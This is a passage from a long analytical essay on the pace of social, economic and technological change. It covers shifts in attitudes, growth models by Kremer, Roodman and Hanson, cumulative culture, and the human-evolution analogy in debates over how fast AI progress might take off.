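The study had different volunteers each year, so it inferred from shifts in whole age groups that individuals had changed. People who choose to take such a test are also not typical. But the same website recorded almost no change in implicit bias about age or disability, so its visitors were probably not just becoming more tolerant in general.

Kuran's mechanism may explain part of the speed, though people had more often been hiding a fact about themselves than an opinion. As gay people came out, others discovered that they already had gay friends and relatives, which encouraged more people to come out. This effect is plausible but hard to measure.

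The order in which law and opinion changed also varied by issue. Gallup first found majority support for same-sex marriage in 2011, four years before the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide. For marriage between black and white Americans, the law changed first. The court struck down the last bans in 1967, but only 20 per cent of Americans approved a year later, and approval did not reach a majority until the 1990s.

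Attitudes that shift within a few years can shift back. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025, far too quickly for generational replacement to explain. Outside the West, several governments have become less tolerant of homosexuality. Uganda, for example, introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts in 2023.

### The long shadow of the plough

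Other values seem to have lasted for centuries. In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had shaped what people think women should do. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with minding children, so men did most of the field work where people used ploughs. Women did much more of it where people farmed with hoes.

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether traditional plough farming still influences gender roles in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), using records of how more than 1,200 ethnic groups farmed. In countries whose people descend largely from plough users, fewer women now work outside the home, run firms or sit in parliament, and more people say that men should come first when jobs are scarce. Because ploughs save more labour on crops such as wheat and barley than on sorghum or root crops, the team could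 use soil and climate to check that the pattern did not arise merely because societies with unequal values chose the plough. Among daughters of immigrants to the United States, those whose parents came from plough societies were less likely to work than the others, although they faced the same laws and employers.

This is good evidence that families pass on beliefs long after the original reason for them has gone, but weaker evidence that values change slowly. Suppose the share of women working for pay rose from 20 to 60 per cent in a plough country and from 35 to 75 per cent in a hoe country. The gap would still be 15 points, so a study of differences between countries would show that the plough's influence had persisted, even though women's lives had changed radically in both. In the United States, where most people descend from plough users, the share of married women working for pay rose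 from about one in twenty in 1900 to about three in five in 2000.

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Giuliano and Nunn asked why some peoples keep their traditions longer than others. They reasoned that copying one's ancestors is sensible when their world was like one's own. Using temperature estimates going back to the year 500, they measured how much the climate varied from one generation to the next where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had a more stable climate attach more importance to tradition today. Practices such as cousin marriage have also changed less in their countries, and the children of immigrants from those countries are more likely to marry within their own group.

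Richerson and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why farming started late. If that idea is correct, rapid change should make people more willing to give up their traditions, and so speed up later changes in values. But Giuliano and Nunn measured instability over about seventy generations, so their results cannot show whether two or three generations of upheaval would be enough to have this effect.

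## Does the long-run record show steady acceleration or separate jumps?

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, published by the American economist Michael Kremer in 1993, offered an economic explanation for Henry Adams's claim that change speeds up. A larger population has more people who might have a useful idea. Useful ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output kept more children alive, so the population grew and produced even more ideas. If Kremer was right, farming and industry were parts of a single long acceleration. The main rival view is that the world economy has passed through a few long periods, called growth modes, each with its own typical growth rate, and jumped from one to the next.

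### More people, more ideas

The feedback depends on any number of people being able to use the same idea at once. A second farmer needs a second plough, but nobody has to invent the plough again.

Kremer joined this to Malthus's theory of population. In a simple version of his model,

output = *A* × *P*^*α*

where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is the population and *α* is a number below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. When technology improves, the population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. With *α* at two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, so that technology improves at a percentage rate of *g* × *P*. Then

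population growth rate = *g* × *P* / (1 − *α*)

and a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas and then Australia. That order fits the theory, but the comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in their native plants and animals.

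### Why the trend runs to infinity

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit such a model to world output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. The number *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as in Kremer's model.

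Any value of *B* above zero sends output to infinity at a definite date. To see why, consider the quantity *x* = *y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows and reaches zero only when output is infinite. Its percentage growth rate is −*B* times that of output, or −*B* × *s* × *y*^*B*. Multiplying this by *x* gives the amount by which *x* changes each year, and the powers of *y* cancel to leave −*sB*. So *x* falls by the same amount every year and must hit zero. The wait is

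years to infinity = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

Roodman's preferred estimate of *B*, based on data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, is 0.55. At that value each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 68, 47 and 32 years, and an infinite number of doublings, including the first, would take about 315 years in total. AI Impacts got a similar result, equivalent to a *B* between 0.5 and 0.75, from an older set of figures, though the two sets draw on many of the same population estimates.

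In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones. He then ran the fitted model thousands of times from 10,000 BCE. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. In a sample of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from output in 2019, the median date of explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the model gives almost no chance of avoiding one.

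Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation omits something that starts to matter when growth is fast, such as the time people need to adopt an innovation or the limits of natural resources. When he added exhaustible resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed.

The equation has two failures in describing growth at ordinary speeds. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the intervening data. So the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the earlier trend implied. Since 1960, growth has fallen further and further below the model's predictions.

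On a smooth curve with a *B* of 0.55 that ends in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. By Roodman's figures, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Using this slower rate in the formula above delays the explosion from 2047 to nearly 2070. Growth has fallen short of the trend before. AI Impacts found that, from any date between 1300 and 1950, the trend pointed to infinite growth in the later twentieth century.

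### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and calculated, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The curve had begun to fail within a decade, as the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. The rate has since fallen by half.

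Kremer's loop failed because a gain in output no longer adds to the number of people who might have ideas. In the loop, a richer society raises more children, but after the middle of the twentieth century richer societies had fewer. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One common explanation is that better technology made skills more valuable, so parents chose to educate a few children well instead of raising many.

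Roodman's equation avoids part of this problem because it uses output instead of population. A society whose population has stopped growing can still spend extra income on schools and laboratories and turn more of its people into researchers, but the share of people who do research can't rise forever. If machines could do the research, extra output could buy extra researchers again, which is why the old feedback interests AI forecasters.

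Roodman answers those who find steady growth more natural by arguing that economists have no good theory of it. In Robert Solow's standard model, output settles into constant growth because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate. If technology instead depends on how much a society invests in it, steady growth requires an unlikely balance of forces. Yet American income per person has grown by a remarkably steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen to a quarter of its former rate. The lack of a good theory is a problem for economists, but it is a weaker argument about future growth, because two centuries of steady growth happened whether or not anyone can explain them.

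### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted separate exponential curves to two million years of world output. The figures here are from his May 2000 revision unless another version is named.

Most of Hanson's data came from the economic historian DeLong (1998), who estimated early output from population. DeLong also multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. Both figures are doubtful. Roodman points out that the first comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants, which can be far below the number alive. The second seems to be a mistake,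 because the area and population density behind it give nearly ten million.

Hanson first modelled the economy as a sum of growth modes, each growing at its own constant rate from the beginning. The fastest mode starts out too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the rest and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. A good fit required four terms, and the third, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history. It seemed to be needed only because the change to industry was too gradual for a simple sum to fit.

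So he replaced the sum with a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

combined output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is the output of the new one, and *a* controls how they interact. When *a* is 1, the formula is a sum. When *a* is very large, the result is the bigger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly once the new mode is ahead. When *a* is close to zero, the economy moves from one growth rate to the other very slowly.

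The growth rate of the whole economy shows why. It is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*). The table shows that weight at three stages, for an ordinary sum and for the two values of *a* that Hanson estimated.

| Size of new mode relative to old | Farming (*a* = 2.4) | Ordinary sum (*a* = 1) | Industry (*a* = 0.094) |
|---|---|---|---|
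| One hundredth | 0.002% | 1% | 39% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A hundred times | 99.998% | 99% | 61% |

Hanson's interpretation is that farming replaced hunting, because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories made better tools for farms. His two models gave these results:

| | Sum of four terms | CES formula, three terms |
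|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time in farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time in the unnamed mode | 58 years | – |
| Doubling time in industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004. Hanson's models fit better, but this is weaker evidence for separate modes than it looks, because a more flexible curve will nearly always fit better. Each of his models has eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

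Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years also needs explaining, since the world economy has never doubled that quickly. In the CES model, the change to industry only reached its halfway point in 2020 and is still under way. On those numbers, output should have doubled about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century. It really took 19 years to double, and DeLong's allowance for new goods explains only part of the difference. The slowdown is therefore a problem for Hanson's model as well as Roodman's.

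### The next mode

Hanson forecast the next jump by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 240 from hunting to farming, and by about 150 from farming to industry. It also fell by about 150 in a third case he added, the change from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the growth of the human population. If the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years fell by similar factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

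Three similar factors make the estimate look precise, but it depends heavily on the choice of formula. The sum of four terms fits almost as well and gives a next doubling time of about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's own forecasts also changed a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of his paper gives it in days.

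His dates for the jump are at least as uncertain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120.

Hanson ran one good test, using only data up to 1900. The four-term model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold, which is an impressive match for a curve fitted to such rough data. The CES model predicted 22-fold growth because it put the transition 40 years too late, though it got almost the same final doubling time. But the industrial mode was already visible in the figures by 1900, so the test shows that the method can project a mode that has begun, not that it can predict one beforehand.

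### Could the change take only five years?

Hanson's most important claim about compression, made in his blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, is that each past jump took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so he expects the next jump to take about five years. Within one or two terms of government, an economy like today's would become one that doubles every few weeks.

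This rule rests on only two cases, and farming is a weak test of it. A quarter of the hunting doubling time is 56,000 years, so domestication could have taken 200 years or 10,000 and still fit the rule easily.

The remaining transition to test is the one to industry, where the limit is a quarter of the farming doubling time, or about 230 years. Britain's transition took 80 to 100 years, so it passes. The world's may not, and Hanson's data are for the world. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson's own 2004 essay, describes the transition to industry as unfinished. By the CES formula, the growth rate takes about 430 years, nearly half a farming doubling time, to go from 10% to 90% of the way between its farming and industrial levels.

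The formula also suggests a different rule, that the length of a transition depends on the new mode's speed and the power *a*, and hardly at all on the old doubling time. If the next mode doubled output every 2.3 weeks and complemented the present economy as industry complemented farming, the same transition would take about three years, close to Hanson's five. But if it doubled output once a year, the transition would take about 80 years at industry's value of *a* and about three years at farming's. The historical record alone therefore doesn't imply a five-year transition, which has to be assumed along with the very short doubling time.

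Hanson's forecast also depends on where he drew the boundaries between growth modes. He chose the number of modes by how well the curves followed the data, and took their names from the usual division of history. If he had accepted the unnamed 58-year mode as real, the last two jumps would have been only 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next economy might double every year or every four years instead of every fortnight.

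### How good are the data before 1500?

Both models need figures for periods when nobody was counting. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six sets of population estimates and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones joked that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", and Kremer and Roodman both use the figures they compiled.

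The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues against steady acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fitted the growth equation to population data that stopped at 1700. Those data were consistent with values of *B* from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth (*B* = 0). The test has to stop before the industrial revolution because a single change in the growth rate can look like steady acceleration. If a population did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2 per cent a year, a fit to the whole period would still give a *B* above zero.

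Garfinkel looked for better evidence in radiocarbon dates, since a region with more people leaves more charcoal and bones to date. In many regions, the dates show a burst of population growth when intensive farming began, then a long period with little growth or even decline. Because the bursts came in different millennia, adding them together could make world population growth seem to speed up gradually even if every region had jumped, just as averaging many villages could hide a quick domestication in each. If this is right, there was no clear acceleration between the spread of farming and the run-up to industry. However, Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is useless for this purpose.

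Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that the industrial revolution was a "phase transition", in which some barrier to growth was overcome, which is how most economic historians he has read describe it. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and a comparable level of technology, yet it produced few of the key inventions. North and South Korea have grown at very different rates for reasons unconnected with size. Kremer's theory also has an awkward implication. On some versions of the model, if the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BC had lived on a planet large enough to support today's population, they would soon have been inventing faster than we are.

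### The replies of Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had partly tested the wrong claim, because much of the critique was aimed at a *B* of 1, but growth accelerates without limit at any *B* above zero. Garfinkel accepted this. His range for *B* before 1700 stops just short of Roodman's 0.55, so the early data can hardly settle the matter.

Roodman's forecast also changed little when he raised or lowered the ancient estimates, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he moved all the figures in the same direction. Errors that overstated growth in one millennium and understated it in the next would be more serious, because they would change the pattern of growth.

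Paul Christiano sided with Roodman in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for the years from 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. But he thought this left people with whatever they would have believed without those figures, and that a single process with random ups and downs is a simpler belief than two unexplained jumps. The three-mode model also fits badly after 1500, when the data are best.

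Christiano also argued from arithmetic that growth must have sped up at some point between the first farms and the first factories. On the usual figures, the world economy grew about fivefold between 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have expanded about 13,000-fold, which nobody believes. He conceded that the weak point is the estimate for the year 1. If that estimate is half the true figure, growth after it was much slower, and the same calculation gives about a hundredfold expansion, which is quite plausible.

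Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed most sharply about causes. Garfinkel had listed many ways in which industrial societies differ from farming ones, including energy sources, education, law and attitudes to commerce. Christiano objected that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because all those things would have to change together. Garfinkel replied that they might have set one another off, as trade, high wages and machinery did in Robert Allen's account of Britain. Christiano found the change from foraging to farming a more natural jump, because the supply of farmed food can expand quickly once it exceeds the supply of foraged food.

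Christiano has the stronger argument about simplicity, but simplicity counts for less when the simple model failed to predict both the industrial revolution and the past sixty years. Roodman nearly conceded this. He called it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and said that the episodes might all be in the past, but he objected that nobody has written down a theory of why they occur. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the beginnings of modern industry were already growing two million years ago.

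### When one technology leaps ahead

Single technologies offer many more cases than whole economies do. Grace (2020) reported on a search by AI Impacts for sudden leaps in the history of technology. The group measured each leap by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If ships had been gaining one knot every fifty years and a new ship was suddenly three knots faster, that would be a leap of 150 years.

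The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* covered 38 trends in 21 case studies and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend. Another five clearly produced advances of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more were smaller or harder to judge. *Historic trends in technological progress* lists the first two transatlantic telegraph cables among its extreme examples. The 1858 cable put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of trend, and the 1866 cable added a further 1,335 years.

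These numbers partly reflect how slow the earlier trend was. Ships had been getting faster so gradually that almost any electrical signal would have counted as millennia of progress. AI Impacts also looked specifically for likely jumps, so ten events in 38 trends is not the rate one would find among technologies picked at random. Still, the search shows that technology sometimes jumps.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that whole civilisations jump than that single technologies do. World output did not change suddenly after the transatlantic cables of 1858 and 1866, because sending messages across the Atlantic was a tiny part of what people did. The economic historian Anton Howes made a related point to Garfinkel. He argued that every invention has a limited effect, large for the first users and small for the last, and that a long rise in output is a succession of many such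 effects. Growth speeds up when they follow each other more quickly or affect larger parts of the economy. World output can therefore rise smoothly even when a single technology leaps ahead.

### What a forecaster can do with this

If Roodman's equation is right, growth should pick up fairly soon. Starting from the growth rate of 2000–19, output would double in about 16 years, then in 11, then in 7, and after three doublings it would be growing by more than 11 per cent a year. That would change the world within two generations, without a sudden break. But the forecast depends on the old feedback regaining its strength. Growth has been falling behind the trend since about 1960, and the equation doesn't show what would reverse this.

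If Hanson is right, slow growth today is not evidence against a jump soon, because the last decades of a growth mode look much like any others. The only way to tell that a jump is coming would be to identify a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new rate. Christiano describes how this could happen with AI. An automated sector that doubles every year or two would add around 5 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and twice as much a year or two later.

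Garfinkel's phase transition is consistent with a more modest forecast, in which industry removed a set of barriers once and no comparable set remains, but it doesn't imply that forecast. Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth* that if a new growth mode appeared two centuries ago, we have to ask whether an even faster one is possible. Garfinkel himself says that because growth has jumped twice, anyone fully convinced by the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent, though he doesn't say when it would happen.

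So the shape of the curve matters less to forecasters than the long dispute over it suggests. Whether growth accelerated steadily or in separate jumps, it is a mistake to assume that it will stay near its recent rate merely because it has done so for as long as anyone can remember. Neither account identifies a cause that is at work now, so anyone forecasting rapid change needs other evidence. Christiano sums up the lesson he draws from the historical record as "maybe, maybe not", and therefore concentrates on what is happening in technology.

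## Does faster learning explain why later transitions were quicker?

Faster learning could have shortened the great transitions, and could still be doing so. The first farmers learned by watching and talking to one another. Britain's engineers also had printed books, schools and scientific societies, so they could build on far more of what others had discovered. If better ways of passing on knowledge explain the difference in speed, AI might shorten the next transition by improving learning again.

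A person can learn a neighbour's technique in an afternoon, but genetic change is the slowest way for a species to adapt, because a useful mutation spreads only as its carriers leave more descendants. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calculates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 875 generations, or some 23,500 years in humans, to spread through a population of 500,000.

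### Measuring the pace of culture

The anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested whether culture really does change faster than bodies. He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the size of longhouses, and compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. He measured both in darwins:

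rate in darwins = ln(later size / earlier size) / time in millions of years

The artefacts changed at an average rate of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187 (ignoring whether sizes rose or fell), but this comparison is unfair because rates look faster over short intervals. A finch's beak may grow in one year and shrink in the next, so measurements a year apart record changes that cancel out over a thousand years. Perreault estimated how each kind of rate falls as the interval lengthens, which let him compare the two over equal periods.

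| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Culture still changed faster when he measured change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years. He concludes that culture lets a long-lived species adapt as fast as normally only short-lived species can.

Perreault thinks at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record comes from how change is measured. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely, so they measure changes in them over shorter intervals, which makes the changes look faster. By Perreault's estimate, artefacts measured over 10 years seem to change about 16 times as fast as artefacts measured over 1,000 years, even if the underlying pace is the same.

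Perreault's data measure how much artefacts changed, not whether they improved, and an arrowhead can double in length without working any better. He also used only populations that stayed in one place, because a sudden change might mean that new people had moved in, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes. A later study by Armand Leroi's team found that pop songs, novels and cars changed about as fast as some animal populations. Leroi told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly have changed much faster. Perreault objected that the animals in the comparison had generations of only about a year.

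### Knowledge that accumulates

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. *The origins of human cumulative culture* compares this to a ratchet, because the gains build up without slipping back. Other cultural traits, such as the size of an arrowhead, can drift up and down indefinitely. Chimpanzees have traditions and sometimes teach, but nobody has seen them build on earlier tools to make anything with more than three parts.

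A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters so much. If each generation keeps a share *f* of its techniques and adds *n* new ones, the total settles at

number of techniques = *n* / (1 − *f*)

A people that invents five techniques a generation and keeps 90 per cent of what it knows will end up with 50 techniques. If it keeps 99 per cent, it will end up with 500. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) reached a similar result with a fuller model. In it, small improvements in copying were enough for culture to start accumulating, while the rate of entirely new inventions had little effect.

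Writing preserves knowledge that nobody alive remembers, and printing makes so many copies that one fire cannot destroy them all. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century. Schools teach in a few years what took centuries to discover, and since 1665 researchers have been able to read in scientific journals what others have already tried.

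The history of farming offers some support for the idea that learning made later transitions faster. Domesticating wheat took millennia instead of a century or two largely because the first cultivators did not know what to do. Societies that started farming later also tended to form states sooner after they started, which fits this explanation.

The evidence from industrialisation is less clear. Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities with a printing press before 1500 grew about 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one. But printed books were common in Song China, which did not industrialise, and productivity growth in England did not begin until about 150 years after Gutenberg. Better ways to learn seem to have been necessary for industrialisation, but far from enough to start it.

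### The collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that a society's inventiveness depends less on how clever its members are than on how many there are and how well they learn from one another. He calls this network of minds a collective brain.

Henrich illustrates it with two imaginary peoples. One in ten "Geniuses" works out a certain invention alone, but each Genius has only one friend to learn from. One in a thousand "Butterflies" works it out, but each Butterfly has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention manages to learn it half the time. If *p* is the chance of inventing it alone and *n* the number of friends, the share of people who have the invention, *q*, settles where

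*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *q*/2)^*n*]

Only 18 per cent of the Geniuses end up with the invention, compared with 99.9 per cent of the Butterflies.

The example works because a person can learn the whole invention from a friend. Deep skill is harder to pass on. Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Together they played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. He had been reading their online discussion, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

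Maxime Derex and colleagues ran a controlled test of group size in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over repeated rounds and could copy one another. Larger groups lost less of the original technique, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

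*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The two sides can reach opposite conclusions because it is unclear what to compare. Sixteen people make eight times as many attempts as two, so their best net should be better even if nobody learns from anyone else.

Other experiments support Derex's finding. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles in chains, with each generation able to see the previous one's work. Chains with three people per generation made more progress than chains with one. Alongside Derex's experiment, Nature reported one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in which people recreated a picture on a computer. Performance improved over the generations when people could learn from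 five predecessors, but not when they had only one.

Evidence from real societies is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. In an earlier comparison of 34 hunter-gatherer societies, Collard found no such link.

### The Tasmanian dispute

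Henrich first developed the idea in 2004 to explain the loss of skills and tools in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago and left a few thousand people there. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but by the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians did neither. They also had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or talent, and a large population has more of those few. The average level of skill changes each generation by

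−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far the typical copy falls short, *β* is how much the copies vary and *N* is the population. A skill survives only if this is zero or more. If *α* is eight times *β*, that takes about 1,700 people. A slightly harder skill, for which *α* is nine times *β*, takes about 4,600. A shrinking or isolated population would therefore lose its most difficult skills first.

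Dwight Read disputed this explanation years before he reanalysed Derex's experiment. He argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and that among hunter-gatherers the risk of going hungry predicts how complex their tools are better than population does. People who could hunt seals and gather shellfish may have had little need for fish. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and others argued that the wider archaeological record does not support population size as an explanation either.

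Tasmania cannot settle the argument because it is a single case, and isolation, climate and diet all changed there over thousands of years. The experiments show that the effect is possible among strangers in a laboratory, but not how large it was in history.

### Was the human transition sudden?

The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that modern human behaviour appeared quite abruptly about 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and finely made bone tools became common. He suggested that a mutation set off this transition, the largest of all, by changing the brain, perhaps in a way that made fully modern language possible.

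Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that Klein's revolution was largely a product of where archaeologists had dug. The European record changes sharply because modern humans arrived there from elsewhere. In Africa, blades, pigments, long-distance trade and other supposed signs of modernity appear at different times and places over more than 200,000 years.

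Later finds have mostly supported them. Longrich explains in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* that people who looked like us lived about 300,000 years ago, and that brains may have become modern long before culture did. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* lists pigments, perforated beads and burials associated with Neanderthals, which are hard to reconcile with a mutation unique to our species.

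McBrearty and Brooks's gradual account has needed revision too. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence and found that innovations appeared in one region, lasted for a while and often vanished. Modern behaviour neither arrived as a complete "package" at one moment nor built up steadily across the continent. They give a large role to population size and contact between populations, and see no direct link to a change in the brain.

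Even a real jump in the record would not prove that brains had changed. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a model in which culture alone can produce sudden shifts, because some inventions change the conditions for further invention, for example by allowing the population to grow. It also warns that a patchy record can make gradual change look sudden.

### From human evolution to AI

Some forecasters of abrupt AI progress rely on a comparison over a longer timescale, between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are roughly four times as large as chimpanzee brains but otherwise similar, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. They argue that if modest changes to a brain brought such a gain in power, modest changes to an AI system might do the same.

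Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, saving energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained useful enough to justify the energy it used. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that later improvements took natural selection much longer than earlier ones. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead, and an AI that redesigned itself would become a better engineer with each improvement.

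Paul Christiano, who proposed the doubling-time test for takeoffs, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so intelligence rises only when it helps with that. The ancestors of chimpanzees were under little pressure to become good at technology, so easy improvements went unused until conditions changed. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early, and progress should be smoother.

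This works only if developers rarely miss a simple and powerful change. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions that assumption, and a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* agrees that this is the point in dispute. Developers can miss such a change. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a question raised an existing language model's score on one arithmetic test from 18 to 79 per cent. That supports Yudkowsky on single skills, but it did not cause a sudden advance in AI as a whole that year.

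The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues instead that humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on far more of what they learned. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn dies with them. Pope supposes that a human brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their successors, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

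Pope thinks AI has no such barrier to passing on knowledge, because developers already train each large model on vast amounts of recorded human knowledge. They train each new model from scratch, but reusing the computing spent on earlier models would gain them little. If each model takes ten times as much computing as the last, all its predecessors combined took only 11 per cent as much as it does.

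Pope's figure of 100,000 is an estimate built entirely on assumed numbers. Over a thousand years, Perreault's artefacts changed only about seven times as much as animal bodies, though the size of a pot is a poor measure of knowledge. Pope also separates humans too sharply from other animals, many of which have some traditions. Yudkowsky had already considered the idea that culture was a one-time gain. He asked why, if so, printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, and suggested that humans might be only 1 per cent of the way across the threshold. AI systems that could pass complete skills to one another would be much further across.

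Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he argues that human evolution gives no reason to expect one. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since their mechanisms never match exactly. The objection is fair, but a comparison loses most of its force when the cause of the earlier event is missing from the later one.

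### Byrnes's case for a jump

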